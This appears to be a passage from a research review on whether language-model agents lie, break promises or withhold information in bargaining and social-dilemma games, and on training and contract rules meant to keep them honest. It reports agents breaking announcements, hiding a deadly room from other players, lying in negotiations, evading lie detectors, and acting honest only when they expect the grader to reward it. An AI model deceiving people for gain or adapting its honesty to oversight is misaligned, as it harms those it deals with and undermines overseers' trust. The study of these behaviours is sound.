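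This doesn't look like payoff maximization. The order was against the agent's own interest, and announcing a selfish order did nothing to make the others more generous. In El Farol, the Llama agents' payoffs were almost exactly zero, which means nearly all of them announced a visit to the bar and then stayed home. An agent that stays home gains nothing from an empty bar, even if its announcement keeps competitors away.

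The GPT agents' lies, on the other hand, fit the incentives but seem to have deceived hardly anyone. The agents rated each other's trustworthiness at 1.17 on average, where 1 meant a player would "definitely defect/lie", and they ordered the expensive dish themselves. A count of broken announcements therefore doesn't measure how many listeners held false beliefs or how much anyone lost.

In the ten-round Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. The rate fell because they mostly stopped falsely announcing that they would order the cheap dish. Their average payoff remained at 2, so they had not begun to cooperate.

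In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% to 5%, but its agents contributed almost nothing throughout. Claude became both more honest and more cooperative, as its rate fell from 100% to 8% and its average contribution rose from zero to about 2 of the 5 available tokens. Llama's rate stayed above 80%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 became less reliable, breaking 10% of its announcements in the first round and about a third from the fourth round on.

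### One trusting agent among cheats

Lies did more damage when different models played together. Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four agents of another model in the Diner's Dilemma and had it announce first. The Llama agent earned 0.82 per round compared with 2.37 for the GPT-5.2 agents, and 0.02 compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents.

These payoffs imply that the GPT and Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to how the models treat announcements. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, as if they had made a commitment, much like the credulous listeners in Kartik's model. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though the agents saw after every round who had broken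 their word.

One published result does not fit this account. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 2.85 more per round than the GPTs. For that to happen, the GPT agents must have ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, a rate they never reached in all-GPT groups, and the paper does not explain the change. By contrast, Llama lost to Claude in every arrangement tested.

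GPT-5.2 and Claude each earned exactly 2 when they played together, because both ordered the expensive dish in every round. Around 90% of their announcements were false in the first round, but none were by the fourth. Over the same rounds, their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 as each learned to rely on the other to be selfish, although neither agent's payoff improved.

Ignoring announcements can also raise an agent's payoff without harming anyone. In El Farol, a single Claude agent among four Llamas earned 7.40 per round because the Llamas kept announcing that they would go to the bar and then staying home. The Llamas earned almost nothing, but they would have earned nothing at home whatever Claude did.

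### Promises that models did not make

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion study of one-shot games, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in the same six games. The models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models had not made these announcements themselves. The researchers told each model in the prompt what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then asked what it would do. This let them give every model the same situations, but it also means the results cannot show a model making an insincere promise.

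The assigned announcements also included ones that no sensible player would have chosen. Suppose the prompt states that the model has announced an effort of 5 in Weakest Link and that another player has announced 0. If that player means it, the model would lose 10 points by keeping its promise, and nobody would lose anything if it broke the promise. The researchers used every possible combination of announcements, so the 56.6% depends on how many such situations the games contain and does not estimate how often models break promises they choose to make.

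In the study, models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. This suggests that potential harm to others made the models somewhat less likely to break their word, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, which may explain part of the gap.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate 20,428 of the models' explanations for breaking their word. Most explanations showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise, and the researchers conclude that the typical failure is "unreflective payoff optimization". That is plausible when someone else wrote the promise, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the promise and left it out of its explanation. In the repeated games, where the prompt asked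 for a plan, the models usually described the breach in advance.

### Promises in Diplomacy and threats in a war game

Players in Diplomacy choose what to promise and to whom. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text so that ordinary language models can play the full game. They tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against the orders France gave next.

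Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between. The type of promise mattered more than the model:

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Staying neutral | 10–30% |
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 19–49% |
| Joint attack | 60–78% |
| Supporting another player's unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom, but some of these betrayals were probably mistakes, because the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while supporting an ally takes a valid order for the right unit. Models often got support orders wrong, and the game rejected between 6 and 14% of their orders in the wider benchmark.

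The judges also agreed only moderately when the researchers repeated the check on 50 messages. They compared promises only with later orders, so they could not distinguish insincere promises from sincere ones that France dropped. Cicero's rate of under 1% is not a suitable benchmark here, because it was a share of all messages and covered only promises of specific moves.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied threats as well as promises. Twenty agents, all run by GPT-5-mini, built up industry and armies and could attack their neighbours. They also shared a natural resource, and the game would end for everyone if they exhausted it. Each turn, an agent could declare that it would attack a particular agent on the next turn, or nobody.

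The agents had not been told that they could lie, but 44% of their declarations turned out false. This rose to 65% when the prompt explicitly allowed lying. In most of the false declarations, the agent either did not carry out a threat or attacked a different target from the one it had announced. The share of declarations followed by an attack on a different target doubled from 17% to 34% when lying was allowed.

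The 44% includes changes of mind, because a turn passed between the declaration and the attack, and the researchers did not record what the agent had planned. The increase to 65% is better evidence of deliberate lying, since the permission to lie was what changed.

Attacks after a promise of peace made up about 0.4 to 2% of all declarations. Bhandary and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents avoided direct betrayal, but whether they did depends on how many promises of peace they made. If, for example, only 5% of declarations promised peace, a figure of 2% would mean that the agents broke 40% of those promises.

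### Lies about private facts

Besides making promises, bargaining models make claims about facts that only they know. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate with each other in scenarios adapted from business school courses. A judge model read each side's private instructions and counted that side's false statements about its limits, its alternatives or the rules, as well as invented facts such as a boss's refusal. It did not count vague claims, such as having a tight budget, so the counts leave out much of what could be called paltering.

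The lie rate, or number of lies per message, was about 0.11 for Grok 4, 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.34 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for Gemini 3 Pro. It was often much higher when price was the only issue than when the parties could trade concessions on several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 0.50 in the price negotiation and 0.23 in the others, while o4-mini-high's rates were 0.47 and 0.06.

One would expect this pattern if conflict encourages lying, because one side's gain on price is the other's loss. Another explanation, from Zhu and colleagues, is that the most persuasive claims in a price negotiation are about costs, deadlines and rival offers that the other side cannot check. The price negotiation also had a different story and different roles, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

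Models that lied more than their opponents took a larger share of the gains, but the link was weak. One additional lie per message was associated with a share about 3.2 percentage points larger. At that rate, the difference in lying between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would correspond to less than one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues did not experimentally vary how much the models lied, so even this small advantage may come from something else, such as harder bargaining.

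The judge's counts correlated fairly well (0.755) with those of two human annotators, but eight judge models agreed poorly on what counted as a lie. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

Zhu and colleagues also had business students negotiate with GPT-5. As the buyer of a property, the model captured 60% of the gains in deals with students. In a job negotiation over several issues, the two sides split the gains about evenly. Neither side could break its word about the final terms, because the software recorded a deal only when both had confirmed it. The games with Cicero, in which both sides seldom broke specific promises, are more informative about promises between people and an AI.

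### Keeping a danger secret

Many tests of deception in language models use games such as Werewolf and Among Us, in which some players have a secret role and win by hiding it. *Even More Deception* uses a version of Werewolf in which two of the eight players are werewolves, who kill a villager each night and then join the discussion about who did it. Because werewolves must hide their role to play well, their lies show that a model can deceive when its role calls for it, but not whether it would deceive for a payoff alone.

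The study also contains a more relevant comparison, in which a player kept its role but received a new goal. The Seer, a villager who can discover other players' roles, normally wants the village to win. When its instructions made its own survival the goal, the share of its statements that revealed its role or its discoveries fell from 53% to 37%, averaged over four models. The selfish goal thus led the player to withhold information even though its role did not call for secrecy.

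In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested private information in a game with no deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one a death room. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents in the same food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. Anyone in the death room loses 1. Only one agent knows which room is deadly, and the others do not know that anyone has this information.

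The players' interests only partly conflict. If all four agents avoid the death room and spread out evenly, two score 2 and two score 1, for an average of 1.5. If one agent enters the death room, the other three can each have a food room to themselves and score 2. By keeping the secret, the informed agent can therefore gain about half a point on average, while the victim loses 2.5.

Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times. Casey and colleagues classified 73% of the runs as deceptive, with rates for individual models ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Larger models were no less deceptive than smaller ones in the same family.

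However, the agent lied in very few of these runs. It made a false statement about a room or about what it knew in only one, and in three more it offered to take the death room and then went elsewhere. In nearly all the others, it either proposed the death room to somebody else, as Claude Opus 5 did in 90% of its runs, or said nothing and let others choose it, as Grok 4.6 did in most of its runs.

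Proposing the room can plausibly be called deception, because it suggests that the room is worth entering. Silence leaves the others uninformed but doesn't necessarily give them a false belief. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception because their broad definition includes withholding information others need. The instructions to the informed agent also described its knowledge as secret, which some models may have taken as a request not to share it.

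Secrecy brought little advantage. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and the rate was similar in honest and deceptive runs. One reason is that honest agents often failed to convince anyone. Even when the informed agent named the death room, an agent entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% when it did not.

This scepticism did harm here. Among agents who received an honest warning, 44% of those who openly doubted it ended up in the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Their doubt is understandable, since a player might call a food room deadly to keep it.

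### Asking changes the answer

Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without revealing who. The rate of deceptive behaviour fell from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. It also fell sharply for four other models, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

The transcripts suggest that the other agents began asking who had the information, so an informed agent could no longer stay silent and had to either reveal it or deny having it. Most models revealed it, but runs with false statements rose from 1 to 42 out of 392. The agent denied having the information in 39 of those 42 runs, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42.

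Higher stakes for the victim had much less effect. When the informed agent was told in its prompt that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour substantially, from 100% deceptive to 76%. The other models may have treated the deaths as part of a game, so this result does not show how they would act if someone could really be hurt.

### When unenforced talk helps

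Talk can improve results even when nothing forces the speakers to be honest. Once the agents in Four Bridges knew that one of them was informed, they mostly believed its warnings. When the informed agent was honest, the share of runs in which somebody entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4% (one run in 229).

In the war game, too, talk helped to preserve the shared resource, even though many declarations were false. Bhandary and colleagues found that the agents exhausted the resource in 40% of games without declarations and 7% of games with them. The amount left at the end was 26% of the original stock without declarations and 42% with them.

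The benefits were uneven, as the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35% and attacks became slightly more common. Declarations seem to have concentrated the fighting on fewer victims, leaving a smaller population that used less of the resource. In games without a record of past truthfulness, permission to lie raised the average survival rate from 26% to 40% and the share of the resource preserved from 40% to 46%, but it also increased the number of attacks.

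## Training methods meant to keep agents honest

Casey and colleagues changed the game by telling the other players that someone had secret information, which made most of their models more forthcoming. A developer who can't change the game can only change the agent, usually by adding a term to the reward it maximizes.

### A penalty for detected lies

The most direct method is to subtract a penalty whenever a detector flags one of the agent's statements as false. Suppose a lie adds $g$ to the agent's reward, the detector flags it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $F$. Lying then changes the expected reward by $g - qF$, so the penalty deters the lie only if

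$$qF > g$$

A seller haggling over a \$1 surplus on a bag of rice could raise the price by 30 cents by lying about its costs. If the detector flags 60% of such lies, the penalty for a flagged lie must exceed 0.30/0.60, or 50 cents, for lying to lose money on average. With a 40-cent penalty, the seller still gains an average of 6 cents per lie.

False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter lies, as they do for broken promises. If the detector also flags 10% of true claims, lying raises the seller's expected penalty by only $(0.6 - 0.1)F$, so the penalty $F$ has to exceed 60 cents. A seller can avoid false alarms by making no claims.

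The condition must also hold separately for each way of misleading the buyer. Suppose the penalty is \$1 and the detector checks only whether statements are false:

| What the seller does | Extra profit | Chance of a penalty | Expected change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about its costs | 0.30 | 60% | −0.30 |
| Makes a true but misleading claim | 0.20 | 0% | +0.20 |
| Keeps quiet about a defect | 0.10 | 0% | +0.10 |
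| Tells the buyer everything relevant | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Training would replace the lie with the misleading truth. The detector would then find no dishonesty, but the buyer would still overpay, though by 20 cents instead of 30. A larger penalty would not help, because the detector never flags a true claim. Training also favours whichever lies the detector tends to miss. Cundy and Gleave (*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, 2025) found that language models trained with a lie detector could become honest or learn to evade it, depending partly on the detector's accuracy.

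The condition compares average rewards, and training may not follow such a comparison closely. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar threshold on single-agent tasks, rewarding verified honesty instead of penalizing lies. In one task, a model had to judge whether a short program was correct. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so the answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward $b$, even for a buggy program. The answer "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, honesty about a buggy program earns $pr$ on average and bluffing earns $b$.

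Across seven sets of experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Runs well below that threshold usually did. Some runs just below it stayed honest, because training improved the model's honest answers and so raised $p$. Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different error. When $pr$ was three times $b$, both code models tested called about half of the correct programs buggy.

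### A fruit seller with a falsehood detector

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, trained a bargaining agent with a penalty of this kind. A seller of apples, bananas and oranges knows the quality of each fruit and its profit on each, while the buyer knows only which fruits it prefers. They chat in English until the buyer chooses a fruit. The buyer's payoff is its preference for that fruit multiplied by the fruit's quality. The seller's payoff is its profit plus the buyer's payoff, which is included because a satisfied customer may return. The same fruit is best for both in about three-quarters of cases, so the seller often has no reason to mislead.

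Both agents first learned to imitate people from 4,232 human dialogues, and then practised against each other. The seller's reward was 1 if the buyer chose the fruit that was best for the seller and 0 otherwise. The detector looked for phrases that called a fruit the best or the worst and compared them with the fruits' true qualities. Any false claim of this kind reduced the reward by 2. A lie could raise the seller's reward by at most 1 by changing which fruit the buyer chose, so the average penalty exceeded the gain as long as the detector flagged more than half of such lies.

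The table gives the number of "best" and "worst" claims per 423 test dialogues. The figures for the sellers trained on reward are averages over ten stages of training.

| Seller | Claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58 | 18 | 31% |
| Imitates people | 82 | 32 | 39% |
| Trained on reward, no penalty | 40.9 | 13.1 | 32% |
| Penalty of 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 of 4 |
| Penalty of 1 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 26% |
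| Penalty of 2, plus 0.5 for using such phrases | 10.8 | 3.2 | 30% |

With the full penalty, the seller made almost no false claims, but almost no true ones either. Liao and colleagues tried to correct this by halving the penalty or adding a small bonus for using the phrases. The seller then made claims again at some stages of training, but about as many of them were false as without any penalty. The penalty changed how often the seller made such claims, but there was little sign that it made them more accurate.

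This may be because many of the false claims were mistakes. The imitating seller made more false claims than people did, even though it was not rewarded for selling. A seller that cannot work out which fruit is best can avoid the penalty only by not discussing it.

The detector also covered very little of what a seller might say. In one published conversation, a seller trained without the penalty called its apples "very fresh and juicy" when their quality was 4 and its oranges' quality was 10. The detector would not have flagged this, because the seller did not call the apples the best. Liao and colleagues reported deal outcomes only for sellers trained without the penalty, so it is unclear whether avoiding the penalized claims reduced sales.

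### Penalizing false beliefs

A penalty based on the listener's beliefs can cover misleading truths as well as lies. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured how far a conversation moved the listener from the truth:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_{\text{after}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_{\text{before}} \rVert_1\Big)$$

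Here $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, $b$ lists the probabilities the listener assigns to them, and $n$ is the number of messages from the speaker. The double bars denote the sum of the errors over all the facts. A language model playing the listener supplies $b$.

Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer starts out 50% sure of each. The buyer's total error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the seller mentions only the wide driveway and the buyer becomes 90% sure that there is a garage, the error rises to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, although the seller has said nothing false. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, and their ratings correlated more strongly with this measure (0.79) than with a count of false statements (0.61).

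Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B as a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the whole conversation, so the agent can learn from the combined effect of several messages. The published misalignment scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lower score means the buyer's beliefs end up closer to the truth.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
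|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version of the model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitates a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for task reward and low misalignment (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained for low misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO, a training algorithm, lowered misalignment by 78% compared with the standard chat version of the model, but it also lowered the task reward by about a quarter. That loss is substantial, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as no significant sacrifice. Honesty may not have caused it, because the seller trained only for task reward did equally badly. Training the model to imitate filtered conversations halved misalignment and barely lowered the task reward.

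The PPO seller's label, "min-deception", suggests that its reward contained no profit motive for the penalty to outweigh. The seller trained both to profit and to avoid deception had a misalignment of 0.29, and its result is therefore a better guide to games where agents can gain from deception.

The measure also has gaps. If the buyer already believes there is a garage and the seller keeps quiet, the buyer's beliefs do not change and the score is zero. The measure also does not penalize a lie that the buyer does not believe. And because the formula adds up all the errors, a seller can offset one profitable false belief by teaching the buyer several unimportant truths. If the seller with the driveway also makes the buyer certain there is a garden, the total error falls from 1 to 0.9, even though the buyer is still wrong about the garage.

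### Removing the gain from false beliefs

A penalty can outweigh an agent's reason to deceive, but it doesn't remove that reason. Another approach is to train the agent so that it gains nothing by influencing the listener. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tried this in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, using the definition of deception that Ward and colleagues had developed for structural causal games. These are games drawn as graphs, with arrows showing which chance events, decisions and payoffs affect one another.

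Under this definition, a speaker deceives a target about a claim if the speaker intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the speaker does not believe it. Belief and intention both have behavioural tests. The target believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that the claim was false. The speaker intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch strategies were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

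In one war game, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the army knows which. It defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this and decides whether to attack. The army gets 2 points if the enemy does not attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The enemy gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone.

In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army gets 2 points by defending, compared with 1 if it retreats and the enemy attacks. The enemy doesn't attack a defending army because the army is strong 90% of the time. When the army is weak, the enemy has a false belief, because it acts as if the army were strong and would have attacked had it known otherwise. The army also intends to prevent the attack. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak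 army would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2.

To remove the incentive, Sahbane and colleagues used a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen paths in the graph, as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) explains. They deleted the arrow from the army's action to the enemy's decision and trained the army in this altered game. Bluffing could no longer prevent an attack, so the army learned to retreat when weak. In the real game, retreating loses the army 1 point whenever it is weak, or 0.1 points on average.

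The method also removes the reward for helpful communication. In a second game, a speaker knows which of three numbers is correct and a listener has to guess it. The speaker usually gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. Because the speaker's reward depends entirely on the listener's decision, deleting the arrow leaves it no way to affect its reward, so it learns nothing. A bargaining agent would have much the same problem, because it earns nothing unless the other side accepts a deal.

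Sahbane and colleagues therefore also tested a shield, which lets the agent adopt a better strategy only if a check finds no deception in any possible situation. In both games the agent learned the best honest strategy. But the check went through every situation in a one-step game with a listener whose strategy was fixed and known. The shield also needed an honest strategy to start from. A negotiation in English has far too many possible situations to check.

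### Rewards for others' welfare and for following norms

A prosocial reward adds a fraction $w$ of the other player's payoff to the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, breaking a promise to a cooperator raises the agent's payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the cooperator's from 3 to 0. The agent keeps the promise if $3 + 3w \ge 5$, so $w$ must be at least 2/3.

Prosocial rewards, which give weight $w$ to the other agent's payoff, can discourage deception when the victim loses more than the cheat gains. In haggling, a lie that raises the price by 30 cents takes exactly 30 cents from the buyer. The seller's reward rises by $0.30(1-w)$, so lying pays at any $w$ below 1. At $w = 1$, lying about the price doesn't change the seller's reward. In some games a prosocial agent might even lie more, for example to get an ally to make a sacrifice when the ally loses less than the agent gains.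 Unlike a prosocial reward, a penalty for falsehood applies whether or not the lie does any harm.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) compared three rewards by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a cooperator raised the model's payoff from 3 to 4. One version was rewarded with its own payoff and a second with the sum of both players' payoffs. A third had a reward based on a norm, and lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

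Against a partner that copied the model's previous move, the version trained on its own payoff learned to defect. The version trained on the sum learned to cooperate, and the version trained on the norm almost never defected against a cooperator. A fourth version, trained on its own payoff and the penalty together, defected about half the time but also learned to avoid breaking the norm.

These results concern cooperation rather than honesty, because the players could not send messages. A norm against breaking promises could have the same form, with a deduction whenever the agent's action differs from its promise. The deduction would have to exceed the gain from deviating, which is 2 points in the earlier version of the game. An agent trained this way might keep its promises, or it might avoid the penalty by making fewer or vaguer ones, as Liao's seller did when it stopped calling any fruit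 the best.

### Rewards for readable intentions

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, rewarded an agent for revealing its goal through its actions. The agent, Alice, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A; G \mid S)$$

where $I(A; G \mid S)$ is the mutual information between her action and her goal in a given position, the measure that Alon and colleagues used for how much their buyer gave away. A positive $\beta$ rewards her for revealing the goal, and a negative one for hiding it.

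Strouse and colleagues first trained an agent, Alice, alone on a five-by-five grid with a goal in one of the two upper corners. She moved towards the correct side at once when $\beta$ was positive, but when it was negative she went straight up for as long as she could before turning. They then trained a second agent, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it.

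In another game, Bob had the shorter route and could use what he learned to reach the goal first. When Alice had learned to reveal the goal, he beat or tied with her almost every time. Revealing a goal can therefore lower an agent's reward when its partner is also a competitor. If hiding the goal earns more than the bonus for revealing it, an agent trained on both rewards will hide it.

A message can also be informative without being honest, like the managers' false numbers that head office could decode. An agent that always said "left" when it planned to go right would reveal its goal to a listener who knew the habit but mislead a newcomer. Training would need to combine the bonus with a requirement that messages keep their ordinary meaning.

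### Staying close to human behaviour

Training an agent to imitate people, or penalizing it for departing from what people do, gives its words roughly their ordinary meaning, but it also makes the agent lie about as often as people do. When the human sellers in Liao's data called a fruit the best or the worst, the claim was false nearly a third of the time, and a perfect imitator would make false claims at the same rate. Cicero's language model also learned from messages that included human lies.

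Filtering the training examples first can help, as it may have done for Abdulhai's seller. But if the agent is then trained for profit, it still has an incentive to drift toward deception. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a small KL penalty, which did not prevent this drift. They conclude that developers will need measures that target deception directly before deploying such negotiators.

### Does trained honesty carry over?

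As of December 2026, no study appears to have trained an agent to be honest in one mixed-motive game and then either tested its honesty in another game or trained it further for profit to see whether the honesty lasted. The available evidence comes from related tests.

Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other simple games, with new names for the moves. The model trained on the norm still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated everywhere, even in a game where defecting would have produced a larger sum, apparently because it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize joint welfare. When the researchers instead kept the two names from training but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, so what they had learned depended partly on the words. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the test games were too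 similar to the training game to show that the models had learned general principles.

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on selfish payoffs first and then on moral rewards, which partly undid the selfish strategy. Developers who train an honest model to negotiate would be doing this in the opposite order.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested honesty in customer service. In one case, a customer is owed a refund to their card, but the model's private instructions favour keeping the money in the company. The test counts a denial as a lie only if the model has already shown, in answer to a neutral question, that it knows what the customer is owed. Eighteen models lied in about a quarter of these conversations on average, without being told to.

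Training on more honest responses significantly lowered this rate, and training that favoured the company did not significantly raise it. The second result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from small experiments on a few open models and does not show whether training that favours the company would reverse honesty training. Fine-tuning graded on deception also did not make lies more frequent under the incentive, but it made them more successful in conversations without the incentive, so a test that only counts lies could miss a harmful change.

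A model may also behave honestly in training because it expects a grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared models from early and late in the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 line. The researchers gave some copies the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and gave others the reverse. Which belief a copy held had little effect on how often the early model lied, but a large effect for the later model. An agent that is honest for this reason could behave differently in a game where it expects only profit to count, even without further training.

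The closest evidence on later changes in reward comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles. With the reward for bluffing set at 1, a fully correct honest answer earned about 1.39. The untrained model gave fully correct answers 66% of the time, so honesty earned about 0.92 on average, less than bluffing. In models trained on these rewards from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15% of the relevant cases and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 training steps.

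Other copies first trained with no reward for bluffing, then switched to the same rewards. They stayed honest in at least 67% of cases in all three runs. However, the first stage had also raised their success rate to 77%, so honest answers now earned a reward of about 1.07, slightly more than bluffing. That may be why they stayed honest, so it is unclear whether they would do so in a game where lying still earned more.

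## Rules that make honesty pay or remove the choice

Whoever sets the rules of a game can reduce the reward for lying or breaking a promise so that honesty earns more, or can remove the opportunity to do either. The agents can still maximize their own reward.

### Deposits and contracts

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma gives a referee a deposit $d$ before moving. The referee returns the deposit if that player cooperates and keeps it if that player defects.

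| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − d |
| **Row defects** | 5 − d, 0 | 1 − d, 1 − d |

Against a cooperator, defecting now earns $5-d$ and cooperating earns 3, so defecting is worse if $d$ is above 2. Against a defector, defecting earns $1-d$ and cooperating earns 0, so defecting is worse if $d$ is above 1. With any deposit above 2, cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does. A promise to cooperate is then self-committing even between players who will never meet again, and nobody gains by making it insincerely.

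The deposits should take effect only if both players pay them. If only Row paid, Column could still defect and get 5, leaving Row with 0. When both must pay, each player agrees, because it gets 3 with the deposits and 1 without them. The referee also has to see what the players did. If it misses some defections, the deposit, like a penalty for lying, must be larger.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, replaced the referee with payments between the players. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. One agent proposes a contract that requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5. The contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it, and the payment is then automatic. A lone defector then gets −1.5, less than the −1 it would get by cooperating.

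Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if every agent can see the full state and one agent proposes contracts from a rich enough set, the agents reach the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. These are the equilibria that don't depend on threats nobody would want to carry out. The folk theorem for repeated games is much weaker, since it also allows permanent defection.

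They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, but apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and clearing waste earns nothing. A contract transfers reward from the other agents to the one clearing waste, for each piece removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning found good contracts in simple games but did worse in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because an agent cannot judge an offer until it has learned how everyone will behave under it.

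Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then taught them which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, the agents' total reward then matched or exceeded that of a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in a two-agent game with so much space that the agents hardly got in each other's way. The researchers had made the task easier by deciding what each contract would pay for, so the agents chose only the amount.

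Even when both players keep their word, almost all the gains may also go to whoever proposes the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma with deposits, a player who rejects the contract gets 1. The proposer can therefore demand a signing fee of almost 2 and end up with nearly 5, while the other player gets barely more than 1.

### What a contract does not prevent

An enforced contract prevents broken commitments, but not lies told before the parties sign. Suppose a rice seller who would accept \$1 says it cannot go below \$1.90, and the buyer believes it and signs at \$1.90. Enforcing the contract then secures the extra money the seller gained by lying. The negotiators that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained could profit from such lies because their offers were binding but their messages were not. These lies cannot arise in the theorem about contracts, which assumes that everyone already knows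 all the relevant facts.

The power to bind oneself also makes threats credible. Suppose the seller tells a buyer who would pay up to \$2 that it will accept \$1.95 or nothing. The buyer can ignore this threat, because the seller would rather accept \$1.50 than lose the sale. But if the seller first signs a contract with a third party that fines it \$1 for selling below \$1.95, it will refuse \$1.50, and the buyer's best reply is to pay \$1.95. The seller's threat is now honest, and the buyer is worse off than when it was a bluff. If the buyer has also bound itself to pay no more than \$1.05, the two cannot trade.

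Christoffersen and colleagues found a related problem in their own framework. When two or more agents can propose contracts, one may use its contract to improve what it would get by rejecting another's offer, and the group's total can then fall short of the highest possible. Binding promises can also harm outsiders. For example, two competing sellers could use them to keep prices high.

### Evidence that the listener can check

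A contract can cover a lie about a fact if the fact is written into it. For example, a jeweller who says that a diamond weighs one ounce can promise to take it back if it weighs less. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) studied how much a seller would choose to reveal if buyers could hold the seller to every statement. Sellers with poor goods might still say nothing, since being unable to lie does not force them to speak.

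Suppose a used bicycle is worth \$50, \$100 or \$150, each equally likely. Every seller can show or withhold a mechanic's report on its bicycle but cannot forge one. Buyers pay what they expect the bicycle to be worth.

| Sellers who show their report | Expected value of a bicycle without a report | Who gains by showing theirs too |
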